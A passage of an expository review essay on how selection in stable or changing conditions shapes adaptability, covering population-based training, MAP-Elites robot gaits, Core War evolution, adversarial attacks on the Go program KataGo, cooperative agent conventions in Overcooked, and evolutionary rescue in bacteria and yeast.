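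Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) had already shown, in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, that PBT cut the learning rate too early when training networks to classify images. They trained a new network from scratch using the sequence of learning rates that PBT had found. It classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for one trained on a hand-tuned schedule. Since the new network trained alone, its lower accuracy must have come from the learning rates and not from a loss of diverse weights.

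Their solution, FIRE PBT, also used several groups. One group selected networks for current performance, and the others selected them for how fast they improved when trained further. This relied on the assumption that, of two networks that perform equally well with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. The schedules it found reached 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned one. Doulazmi and colleagues instead let some agents train longer before judging them, which requires no such prediction. They did not test their method against FIRE PBT, which has no public implementation.

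### Language models and a stricter rule

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) found selection much more helpful. They trained populations of eight language models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program or another model can check. The tasks included logic puzzles (Enigmata), a mixture of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following (Nemotron), and everyday requests that the model fulfills by writing code (AppWorld). The researchers compared each population with eight models trained independently with the same computing resources.

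The table gives test scores in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Top model" means the model with the highest score on a separate validation set.

| Test | Independent, mean of 8 | Population, mean of 8 | Independent, top model | Population, top model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enigmata, tuned settings | 75.40 | 77.59 | 78.00 | 78.12 |
| Enigmata, poor settings | 40.87 | 76.40 | 45.86 | 76.74 |
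| Nemotron | 49.28 | 60.57 | 56.81 | 62.03 |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99 | 84.73 | 78.47 | 86.90 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.83 | 63.18 | 68.35 | 64.24 |

The difference was largest when both groups started with poor settings, including a learning rate that was too high. The independent models improved at first, then lost most of their gains and never recovered, even though the task had not changed. The population kept improving. Most of its improvement came from copying, since a population that copied models but never altered their hyperparameters still reached 70.07%.

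Averages over all eight models favor the population because copying removes the weak ones. Doulazmi and colleagues scored only the best agent, so the last two columns are closer to their comparison. In those columns, the population's advantage almost disappears on Enigmata with tuned settings and reverses on AppWorld's challenge tasks.

The replacement rule is also stricter than in ordinary PBT. Validation scores for language models are noisy, and Xu and colleagues warn that replacing weights too often reduces diversity. Their rule considers only models in the bottom quarter and compares each with the best model in the population:

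- It replaces the model if the gap is larger than one standard deviation of the population's scores and also larger than 5% of the best score.
- If the gap is too small for that, it changes only the model's hyperparameters, provided the gap exceeds both a tenth of a standard deviation and 2% of the best score.
- Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

For example, suppose the best model scores 80% and the standard deviation is 3 points. A model in the bottom quarter is then replaced only if it is more than 4 points behind the best. One at 77% would keep its weights and get new hyperparameters, while one at 79% would continue unchanged. Ordinary PBT would overwrite both. After a model is replaced or gets new hyperparameters, the rule cannot act on it again for at least 40 minutes.

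It isn't clear how much this rule contributed, because Xu and colleagues did not report a run with the ordinary rule. Copying was still common. The eight-model Enigmata run included 82 replacements, more than enough for one lineage to take over. The models also became more alike in performance. In a further Nemotron experiment with a larger model, the standard deviation across the eight test scores was 0.6 points in the population and 3.4 points among the independent models. The population also started with less diversity to lose, because all eight models came from the same pretrained model, whereas Doulazmi and colleagues trained their agents from scratch.

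None of these PBT studies changed the task during or after training. Xu and colleagues tested their models on new problems, but these came from the same benchmarks as the training problems. The studies show that selection can use up diversity and that this can stop a population from improving, but not that the resulting agents fail when conditions shift.

### An archive of different behaviors

Selection can keep a population diverse. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution of each type. The user first chooses a few features that distinguish behaviors and divides the range of each into intervals, which creates a grid where each cell represents one type of behavior.

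The algorithm starts with random solutions, tests each one, and places it in the cell that matches its behavior. It then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, makes a slightly altered copy, and tests it. The copy is stored if its cell is empty or it outperforms the solution already there. A copy may belong in a different cell from its parent, so a good solution of one type can lead to a good solution of another.

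In PBT, every agent competes with every other, whereas in MAP-Elites a solution competes only with others of the same behavior type. A slow gait therefore survives if no faster solution uses the same gait. Once a behavior type's cell in the archive is filled, it never becomes empty, so the number of types cannot fall. The stored solutions may still share a recent ancestor, because the archive preserves differences in behavior, not ancestry.

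Cully and colleagues used the algorithm to build an archive of gaits for a six-legged robot. They described each gait by the share of time each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg. This gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and after 40 million tests in simulation the archive held about 13,000 gaits. Every test used an intact robot, so the environment was stable during selection.

### Searching the archive after damage

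The researchers then damaged the real robot. They shortened one leg, cut the power to one, or removed one or two. The robot had no information about what was wrong. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and adjusted its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on a missing leg failed, the predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg fell too. The search ended when a gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the archive.

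| Condition | Standard gait, m/s | Gait found by searching, median m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The median search after damage took 66 seconds and eight trials. The robot recovered about half to three-quarters of its undamaged speed. Cully and colleagues repeated each condition 40 times, using eight separately built archives. They also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, and it usually took under 30 seconds to find a way to reach its target.

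The standard gait is a weak comparison because it cannot adapt. But Cully and colleagues also tried a standard search method directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, without the archive, and it found no gait that worked, so the quick recovery depended on the archive. The robot was resilient but not robust, as its familiar gaits failed at once and it then found others that it already had. It could recover because the selection rule, though applied in a stable environment, had kept thousands of gaits that were of no use to an intact robot.

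A later experiment on a four-legged robot gives a closer comparison between one behavior and many. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a system called URSA to walk in many different ways, using five hours of experience on the real robot. They compared it with DayDreamer, which uses the same underlying learning method but learns only one way of walking, and with DOMiNiC, which learns eight ways that must all be nearly as good as the best.

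URSA did best under three of five kinds of damage on the real robot, based on only two runs per method, and under five of nine in simulation. DayDreamer's performance dropped sharply when the front legs were damaged. But in simulation, DOMiNiC's eight good gaits were more useful than URSA's wider variety after severe damage, such as the loss of a whole leg. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that one reason is that URSA produces all its gaits with a single neural network, so some of them rely on the same legs and fail together.

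The choice of what to store also matters. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot with only 24 stored gaits, all variations on the best gait for an intact robot. Kim scored walking quality from 0 to 1 in 108 tests with missing, broken or locked legs. A search modeled on the one by Cully and colleagues ended with gaits that scored, on average, about 0.02 lower than making no change. Kim's own method, which also predicted how well each gait would hold up over time, scored 0.086 higher than making no change. Scores stayed low after a leg was lost or broken, whichever method the robot used. Kim did not test a larger or more varied set of gaits, but 24 such similar gaits probably offered little that a robot with a missing leg could use.

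## How agents overfit to their opponents and partners

The robots that lost a leg faced a change in their own bodies. For agents that compete or cooperate, a change of opponents or partners is also a shift, even if the rules stay the same.

With two agents, the probability that action a₁ by agent 1 in state s leads to state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum covers every action a₂ available to agent 2, and π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that agent 2 chooses it. The rules of the game determine the last term, but agent 2's policy determines the weights. Replacing agent 2 therefore changes the consequences of agent 1's actions as surely as new rules would.

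In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per game, the best possible result. If an opponent who favors scissors to the same degree takes over, always playing paper loses an average of 0.25 points per game. Choosing all three moves equally often earns 0 on average against anyone, but training against the rock player would never favor this generalist policy.

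### Programs evolved against one opponent

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of specialization in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponents' code and its own. To kill a process, it places an instruction called DAT where that process will execute it. Some warriors scatter DATs across the memory, some keep copying themselves to new places, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

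Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write new warriors and to alter existing ones. MAP-Elites kept the best warrior of each behavioral type. In a battle of N warriors that lasts T steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally:

fitness of warrior i = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ / (number of warriors alive),

where the sum covers all steps, and Aᵢ is 1 while warrior i is alive and 0 afterwards.

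If one warrior crashes a quarter of the way through a duel of 80,000 steps, each warrior has earned 0.25 points by then. The survivor earns another 1.5, so it wins by 1.75 to 0.25. A warrior that never crashes earns at least 1 of the 2 points and so cannot lose. Many of the results below count ties as successes, so a warrior can succeed just by being hard to kill.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 rounds of altering and testing. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could defeat or tie them. But each evolved warrior had adapted to the one opponent it faced, and on average it defeated or tied only 27.9% of the 294.

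Part of the gap comes from the counting method. The 96.3% figure counts a success by any member as a success for the whole group, which includes a warrior evolved specifically against each opponent. A warrior that the language model wrote without any evolution defeated just 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. That figure leaves out ties, so it is not strictly comparable, but evolving against one opponent almost certainly made warriors better against others too. The evolved warriors were specialists because they gained much more against one opponent than against the rest. Unlike the mutator strains in Lenski's experiment, they had not lost broad abilities that their ancestors had.

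### A growing list of opponents

According to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their relative fitness, because their competitors and parasites are evolving too. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by evolving a warrior to beat a human-written one, then another to do well against both, and so on. They ran the process from 96 starting warriors and varied how many past champions each newcomer had to face, from only the latest up to ten.

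Kumar and colleagues then tested the champions in duels against 317 unseen human-written warriors. The share that a champion defeated or tied, which they call its generality, rose on average over the rounds, whether newcomers faced one past champion or many. The warrior they picked as an illustration was one of the better ones, not an average one, and it defeated 80.1% of the human-written warriors and defeated or tied 84.5%.

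The 96 sets of runs also became more alike in behavior. Champions from different runs came to get similar results against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs.

More rounds also meant more search, because each round added iterations and could start from the earlier champions. If the rounds are equally long, a tenth-round champion comes from ten times as much search as a first-round one. Kumar and colleagues did not report a control with ten rounds' worth of search against one unchanging opponent, which would separate the effect of longer search from that of changing opponents. Some of the rise in generality could therefore come from longer evolution, especially since evolution against a fixed opponent had already improved results against others. However, longer search against one opponent probably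 has diminishing returns. No warrior can earn more than 2 points in a duel, so once a warrior kills its opponent quickly every time, selection has almost nothing left to improve.

Facing more past champions had a clearer effect on cycles, in which warrior A defeats B, B defeats C, and C defeats A. The number of cycles among champions fell by 77% when newcomers faced ten past champions instead of one. The training rule should produce roughly this result. If every champion could defeat all earlier ones, no cycles would be possible, because the newest of any three warriors would defeat the other two. A newcomer that only has to defeat the latest champion may still lose to an older one. The fall in cycles therefore shows that champions could still beat opponents from their own past, but not how they would do against strangers, so the test on human-written warriors was necessary.

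### Is self-play already a changing environment?

Kumar and colleagues' method is a simple form of self-play, in which an agent trains against itself or earlier versions of itself. Self-play can leave an agent unprepared for strangers, even though it seems to be the opposite of selection in a stable environment, with an opponent that improves whenever the agent does. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade each other, contrasts self-play with training against scripted opponents, which often produces policies that handle new strategies badly.

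One reason agents can overfit even when their opponents keep changing is that the changes can go in circles. An agent trained only to beat the latest version of itself in rock-paper-scissors would switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The environment would change each time, but the agent would never learn to handle more than one opponent.

Fictitious self-play addresses this by training each new agent against a mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture approaches one-third of each move, which no opponent can beat on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealized forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium in general. The proof assumes that each round of training finds a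 best response to the existing mixture, but in a complicated game, training finds only a good response among the strategies it happens to try.

The environment also changes less as the list of opponents grows. When a newcomer must face every past champion, the latest champion makes up half of its opponents in the second round but only a tenth in the tenth, so conditions are close to stable again late in training.

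Even in a population that keeps changing, agents face only the strategies that the population produces. If no agent ever tries a certain kind of attack, selection does not favor a defense against it. The decisive test of self-play is therefore an opponent from outside the population, preferably one that has searched for weaknesses, and Go provides an example of such a test.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

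In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

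Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would find ways to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Because it began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo that used little search. It moved on to stronger versions as its win rate rose.

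The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early and then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around an enemy group, then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo made 10 million visits per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

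Amateurs can beat the adversary, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is a cycle like those in Core War, but self-play never exposed it because no version of KataGo played like the adversary. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rarer as players become more skilled. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

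A copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo adapted, showed the same weakness under a different attack method. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues' adversary won 90% of games against it when it did not search and 65% when it made 800 visits per move.

Self-play made KataGo strong against unfamiliar opponents in general but left a weakness that only a deliberate search revealed. It still plays extremely well against people. In a 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with the advantage of a two-stone handicap. According to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the deciding game was mainly a contest for territory, without a chaotic fight in the middle, which gives no sign that Shin used the ring trick.

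### Attempts at defense

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of self-play games. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defense and two others could withstand adversaries that had continued training against them.

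One was an arms race that started from the 2022 network. The researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

For the other defense, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's network processes the board through small local patches, so it might be bad at judging large rings. If that caused the weakness, a transformer trained by self-play should not share it.

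| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, added positions | Retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, added positions | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, added positions | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
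| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move, so every KataGo in the table played above human level. The defenses helped. After the arms race, the separately trained adversary won often at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at higher settings. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every defended system. The "gift" adversary used a new tactic, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

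The arms race resembles the Core War experiment with a long list of past champions. KataGo's training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, and its final version beat all eight earlier adversaries that it had trained to resist, so it had not forgotten old opponents or returned to old weaknesses. It still lost to new adversaries that used the same ring attack with changes to such things as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These changes barely matter to a human player, but KataGo's defense against one version did not reliably work against another.

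KataGo suffered an immediate loss of performance against each new adversary, but it recovered with further training, beating that adversary more than 95% of the time at moderate search settings. This training did not protect it from the next adversary, which caused another loss. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to block them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could train against.

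The transformer had the weakness too, so KataGo's type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, because playing only against an equal that reasons the same way may discourage exploration, but they do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning. A direct test would train some Go programs by self-play and others against a varied population, give both groups equal amounts of training, and then attack them in the same way.

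KataGo's developers were still correcting blind spots in 2025. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions, also warns that a small network released that September appears to have been optimized to beat superhuman opponents and may play badly when it is behind or in an unfamiliar situation. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks that analyze games better. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that switching to transformers will not by itself remove the weakness to ring attacks.

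### Partners and private conventions

Cooperating agents can become dependent on particular partners, even though they have no reason to exploit each other. Suppose two agents have to pass each other in a corridor and score 10 points if they don't collide. One pair might learn to keep right and another to keep left. Each pair scores 10 every time, but when an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, they collide and score 0.

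Researchers can detect this by training many pairs separately and then mixing them. The relative loss is

(average score with the original partner − average score with a new partner) / average score with the original partner.

If pairs are equally likely to learn either side of the corridor, an agent and a new partner will have the same habit half the time. Their average score is 5, a loss of 50%, even though neither agent has become less skilled and the rules have not changed. With m equally good conventions, the loss is 1 − 1/m, or 90% when there are ten.

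Agents that learn independently, each treating the others as part of its environment, adapt to the policies that happen to develop beside them, and this limits how well they work with others. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this dependence joint policy correlation and found that it was a severe problem for such agents.

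Their remedy, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a population of policies and repeatedly calculates a mixture of them, trains a new policy to respond to that mixture as well as possible, and adds it to the population. If the mixture contains partners with different habits, the new policy cannot succeed by fitting the habits of just one. Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO significantly reduced joint policy correlation in games where agents had to coordinate without seeing everything. It also produced robust strategies in a competitive game. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible way to find and remove weaknesses like KataGo's.

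The resources needed for training are a major obstacle. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that a limited budget forces researchers to stop training each new policy early, which fills the population with undertrained policies. Larger populations also bring diminishing returns. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) reduces the data needed by letting agents learn from shared records of play instead of each collecting its own. In complex games, the basic version is biased because agents learn from these records and do not try out their new strategies. Versions that added exploration came about as close to equilibrium as ordinary PSRO with far less data.

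Training with adversaries, as researchers did with KataGo, is a poor way to prepare a cooperative agent for strangers, and *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains why. An adversary's goal is to lower the other agent's reward, and in a cooperative game the easiest way is to ruin the task for both. In the corridor, it would block the way, and its partner would learn nothing useful because no response leads to success. The paper calls this self-sabotage and argues for training methods that prevent agents from acting against their own interests in the game. A useful training partner behaves in unfamiliar ways but still tries to complete the task.

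### New partners or new kitchens

Many tests of cooperation with strangers use Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver meals together in a small kitchen. Agents trained together often do badly with new partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this problem to situations the agents never saw in training, rather than to conflicting conventions. A new partner might stand in a different place or put a plate on a different counter, and the agent may fail because this is unfamiliar, even if no special convention is needed.

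To test this, Gessler and colleagues also trained agents on situations that unknown partners might create. They concluded that most failures with new partners occurred because training had covered too few of the possible situations, and that Overcooked was therefore not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. Practice in more situations can fix unfamiliarity, but an agent cannot learn from it which side of the corridor a stranger will choose.

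*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested whether varied surroundings could replace varied partners. Its method uses no population of partners and instead trains a single policy to cooperate across automatically generated Overcooked kitchens, with about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible layouts. Agents trained in many kitchens did better with partners from outside their own training than agents trained with varied partners did. With people, they also achieved higher cooperation scores than agents from population-based training, and participants rated them more favorably than the best existing methods.

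Training in varied kitchens may help by making fixed routines useless. In a single kitchen, two agents can learn that one always handles the left counter and the other the right, so neither needs to watch its partner. The next kitchen may not have those counters, which makes reacting to the partner more valuable. The agents also see many more situations, which is most of what they need in Overcooked, according to Gessler and colleagues.

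This result leaves open how well varied kitchens would prepare agents for partners with incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to test this harder problem. They showed that exposing agents to every situation during training is not enough for them to coordinate well in OvercookedV2. Some of its tasks also require partners to work out a shared convention during the game. Two agents that can handle any kitchen might still fail at these tasks if each expects a different signal and neither can adjust.

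## What decides survival after a sudden change

An agent that fails with a new partner in Overcooked can try again because the experimenter keeps it running, but a living population can die out before it adapts. If its members leave fewer than one surviving offspring each, on average, the population shrinks every generation and goes extinct unless types that can grow in the new conditions take over soon enough. In this process, called evolutionary rescue, the population can lose nearly all its members before it recovers.

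### A race between decline and adaptation

After a sudden harmful change, the original type (the "wild type") declines by a roughly constant fraction each generation. Meanwhile, any type that can grow in the new conditions multiplies, often from just a few individuals. Total population size therefore follows a U-shaped curve, falling while the wild type makes up most of the population and rising once the new type is common enough.

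Bell (2017) points out in *Evolutionary Rescue* that natural selection continues at full strength in a declining population, but it only delays extinction unless some type increases in number, which requires an absolute fitness above 1.

*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) models the simplest case, in which a single mutation is enough to save the population. The population starts with N₀ individuals, and the environment changes once and stays changed. The wild type then has an absolute fitness of 1 − r, so it declines by a fraction r each generation. The mutant has an absolute fitness of 1 + s − r, where s is its advantage over the wild type. It can rescue the population only if s is greater than r.

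### The chance of rescue by a new mutation

The chance that a mutation arises in time and saves the population follows in four steps:

1. The wild type numbers N₀ at first, then N₀(1 − r), then N₀(1 − r)², and so on. Over the whole decline these add up to N₀/r individuals.
2. Each has a small probability u of carrying a new rescuing mutation, so the expected number of new mutants is N₀u/r.
3. Most new mutants leave no lasting descendants, because a single individual can easily die or fail to reproduce by chance. When s − r is small, each mutant's lineage survives with a probability of about 2(s − r).
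4. The expected number of successful mutants is therefore 2N₀u(s − r)/r. If they arise independently, the probability of getting none is e raised to minus that number.

The chance of rescue is then

P = 1 − exp(−2N₀u(s − r)/r).

The table applies this formula with a mutation rate of one in a million.

| Starting population | Decline of wild type per generation | Growth of mutant per generation | Expected new mutants | Chance of rescue |
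|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 5% | 10 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 10% | 20 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% | 1% | 7 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% | 0% | 7 | 0% |

In the last four rows, the mutant has the same advantage over the wild type (s = 0.15) and only the harshness of the change differs. A harsher change makes rescue less likely because fewer mutants arise before the wild type is gone and each mutant grows more slowly. Rescue goes from nearly certain at a 5% decline to impossible at a 15% decline.

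Chevin and Bridle (2025) review such models in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* and conclude that new mutations can make the difference between survival and extinction only in a fairly narrow range of stress. A population survives milder stress without evolving and dies out under harsher stress even with new mutations. The range is even narrower if harsher conditions also leave fewer helpful mutations.

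Orr and Unckless also calculated how the size of the average rescued population changes over time. If a population of one million declines by 10% a generation and is rescued by a new mutant that increases by 5% a generation, their formulas give a low of about 670 individuals after some 84 generations and a return to one million after roughly 240.

The mutants that survive are mostly those that happened to leave more offspring than expected in their first few generations. In this example, a successful lineage grows, on average, as if it had started with ten individuals instead of one. Recovery would be even slower without this statistical effect, which Orr and Unckless had to include.

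The model leaves out a lot, including adaptation through many genes and competition between different beneficial mutations. Orr and Unckless argue that single genes often matter in responses to sudden, severe changes, such as the use of antibiotics or insecticides.

### Variants already present

A population does not have to wait for a mutation if some of its members already carry one. If a fraction p₀ of the population carries the rescuing variant when the environment changes, and these carriers are few, the chance that at least one lineage survives is about

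1 − exp(−2N₀p₀(s − r)).

This is the earlier formula with p₀ in place of u/r. Standing variation is therefore the more likely source of rescue when p₀ exceeds u/r. With a mutation rate of one in a million and a decline of 10%, the threshold is one carrier in 100,000. The threshold does not depend on the population's size or the variant's advantage, and it closely matched Orr and Unckless's computer simulations.

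The variant's starting frequency depends largely on how it affected fitness before the change. If it reduced fitness by a fraction c in the old environment, mutation kept creating it at rate u while selection kept removing it, which held its frequency at about u/c. Standing variation then matters more than new mutation if c is smaller than r, the population's rate of decline in the new environment.

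Suppose the rescuing variant reduced its carriers' fitness by 1% in the old environment. A population of 100,000 would contain about ten carriers, and its chance of rescue by either these or new mutants would be about 67%. If the variant had reduced fitness by 50%, the population would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing any carriers, and its chance of rescue would be about 11%, little better than with new mutations alone. Antagonistic pleiotropy can thus make extinction more likely, because selection in a stable environment keeps a variant rare if it is harmful there, however useful it would be later.

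These estimates assume that mutation and selection have had time to reach a balance. When a new beneficial mutation takes over an asexual population, most rare variants disappear, so the population would have fewer of them than the formula assumes if a shift came soon afterwards.

Rare variants also make laboratory tests of lost abilities hard to interpret. In Lenski's experiment, most of the evolved populations produced no colonies when Cooper spread about 250 cells on plates containing novobiocin. This was an immediate loss of performance compared with the ancestor, but a whole population might still survive. If one cell in 100,000 were resistant, a sample of 250 would almost never include one, while a flask of 500 million would contain about 5,000.

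Sexually reproducing animals and plants in nature depend mostly on standing variation, according to *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*. The paper describes an experiment on the least killifish, a small freshwater fish. Populations that had earlier passed through a bottleneck, a period of very low numbers, responded 50% more slowly to selection for heat tolerance than populations that had not. The experiment did not track whether populations survived.

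### Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic

Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, tested the effects of diversity and population size separately. They exposed the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to the antibiotic streptomycin at doses that kill nearly all cells.

To test the effect of diversity, they kept eight populations in antibiotic-free broth for about 100 generations and then mixed them. They started some new populations from the whole mixture and others from single clones from it. After a day of growth, the diverse populations averaged more than ten times as many resistant cells as the clonal ones. The researchers then gave each population one of three doses of streptomycin, with ten populations of each kind at each dose.

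After 53 hours, 60% to 80% of the diverse populations had survived, depending on the dose, compared with 40% of the clonal ones. The survivors followed the U-shaped curve, declining for 20 to 30 hours before they grew again. Nearly all of them were resistant, while nearly all the populations that died out were still sensitive when the researchers last detected them. The rescued populations were still less dense than populations that had never received the drug.

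Both groups had the same history in unchanging broth, so the difference in survival came from diversity. The experiment also shows that stable conditions don't always eliminate useful variation, since the diverse populations had acquired their resistant cells without exposure to the antibiotic.

In the second experiment, Ramsayer and colleagues varied the volume of broth. The small populations held 0.4 to 1 billion cells and the large ones 3 to 7.5 billion. Only 3 of 47 small populations survived, compared with 25 of 48 large ones.

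This result is close to what the formula predicts. If the large populations differed only in having 7.5 times as many cells, the exponent should also be 7.5 times as large. Since 3 of the 47 small populations survived, about 39% of the large ones should have survived. The actual rate was 52%, but the prediction is based on only three surviving small populations, so the difference could easily be chance.

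Nearly all of the small populations died out despite starting with hundreds of millions of cells, because mutants resistant to a lethal dose were so rare. Survival depends on how many mutants can withstand the change. That number depends on both the population's size and how often such mutants arise.

### Does past stress help?

Orr and Unckless's model starts at the moment of change, so it leaves out the effects of a long stable past, which could improve or worsen a population's chances. A well-adapted population may be large, which helps. It may also have lost abilities that the new conditions require, in which case it declines faster, and selection may have kept the rescuing variant rare. The mutation rate may also have risen 100-fold, as it did in some of Lenski's populations, and a rise that large would turn the 10% chance in the table into near certainty. Because these effects work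 in opposite directions, the overall effect of a stable past has to be measured in experiments.

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez studied survival in baker's yeast exposed to salt. According to McGill University, they used a robot to follow more than 2,000 populations for many generations. Survival depended on how severe the stress was, how fast it increased and how much salt the populations had already experienced. Their earlier work showed that larger populations were more likely to survive a sudden, severe increase in stress.

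In *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, Gonzalez and Bell (2013) varied how much stress populations had experienced before a sudden change. They grew hundreds of populations of two related yeast species for about 100 generations at a range of salt concentrations that the yeast could survive. They then moved the populations to 150 grams of salt per liter, which kills the ancestral strains of both species. They expected past stress to help, because a mutation that improves growth in moderately salty conditions should often help in very salty ones too.

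Populations from saltier environments survived more often in baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, but less often in its close relative *Saccharomyces paradoxus*. Both results are compatible with the theory, because moderate stress can make tolerant variants more common but can also shrink the population, and the balance may differ between species. Gonzalez and Bell did not determine the cause.

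The survivors were fittest in large populations that had lived with little salt and in small populations that had adapted to a lot of it. A mild environment may prepare a population for sudden change by keeping it large, and a harsh one may do so by favoring mutations that are useful later.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how a population's past affects its risk of extinction, but it compares populations from mild and harsh conditions rather than from stable and varied ones. The two species showed opposite results, so the experiment does not support a general rule that populations from benign conditions are more likely to die out.

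### Sudden against gradual change

A gradual change can make rescue easier by letting a population adapt in stages. Bell explains that a mutation that protects against the current level of stress often gives some protection against slightly higher levels. The population can then persist long enough for a second mutation to arise and extend its tolerance further.

Suppose surviving the final conditions requires two mutations, each of which arises once in a million births. In a population of one million that suddenly starts shrinking by 10% a generation, the expected number of individuals that acquire both mutations at once is 1,000,000 × (1/1,000,000)² / 0.1, or 0.00001. If the stress increases slowly enough, the first mutation can spread while the population is still large. The second then arises about once a generation among carriers of the first.

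Gradual change can still be too fast. Bell cites a theoretical estimate by Bürger and Lynch that a population can keep up indefinitely only if the best value of a trait moves by no more than about 0.1 standard deviations per generation. For example, if the standard deviation of individuals' preferred temperature were 2 °C, the limit would be 0.2 °C per generation. The limit could be much lower for very small populations.

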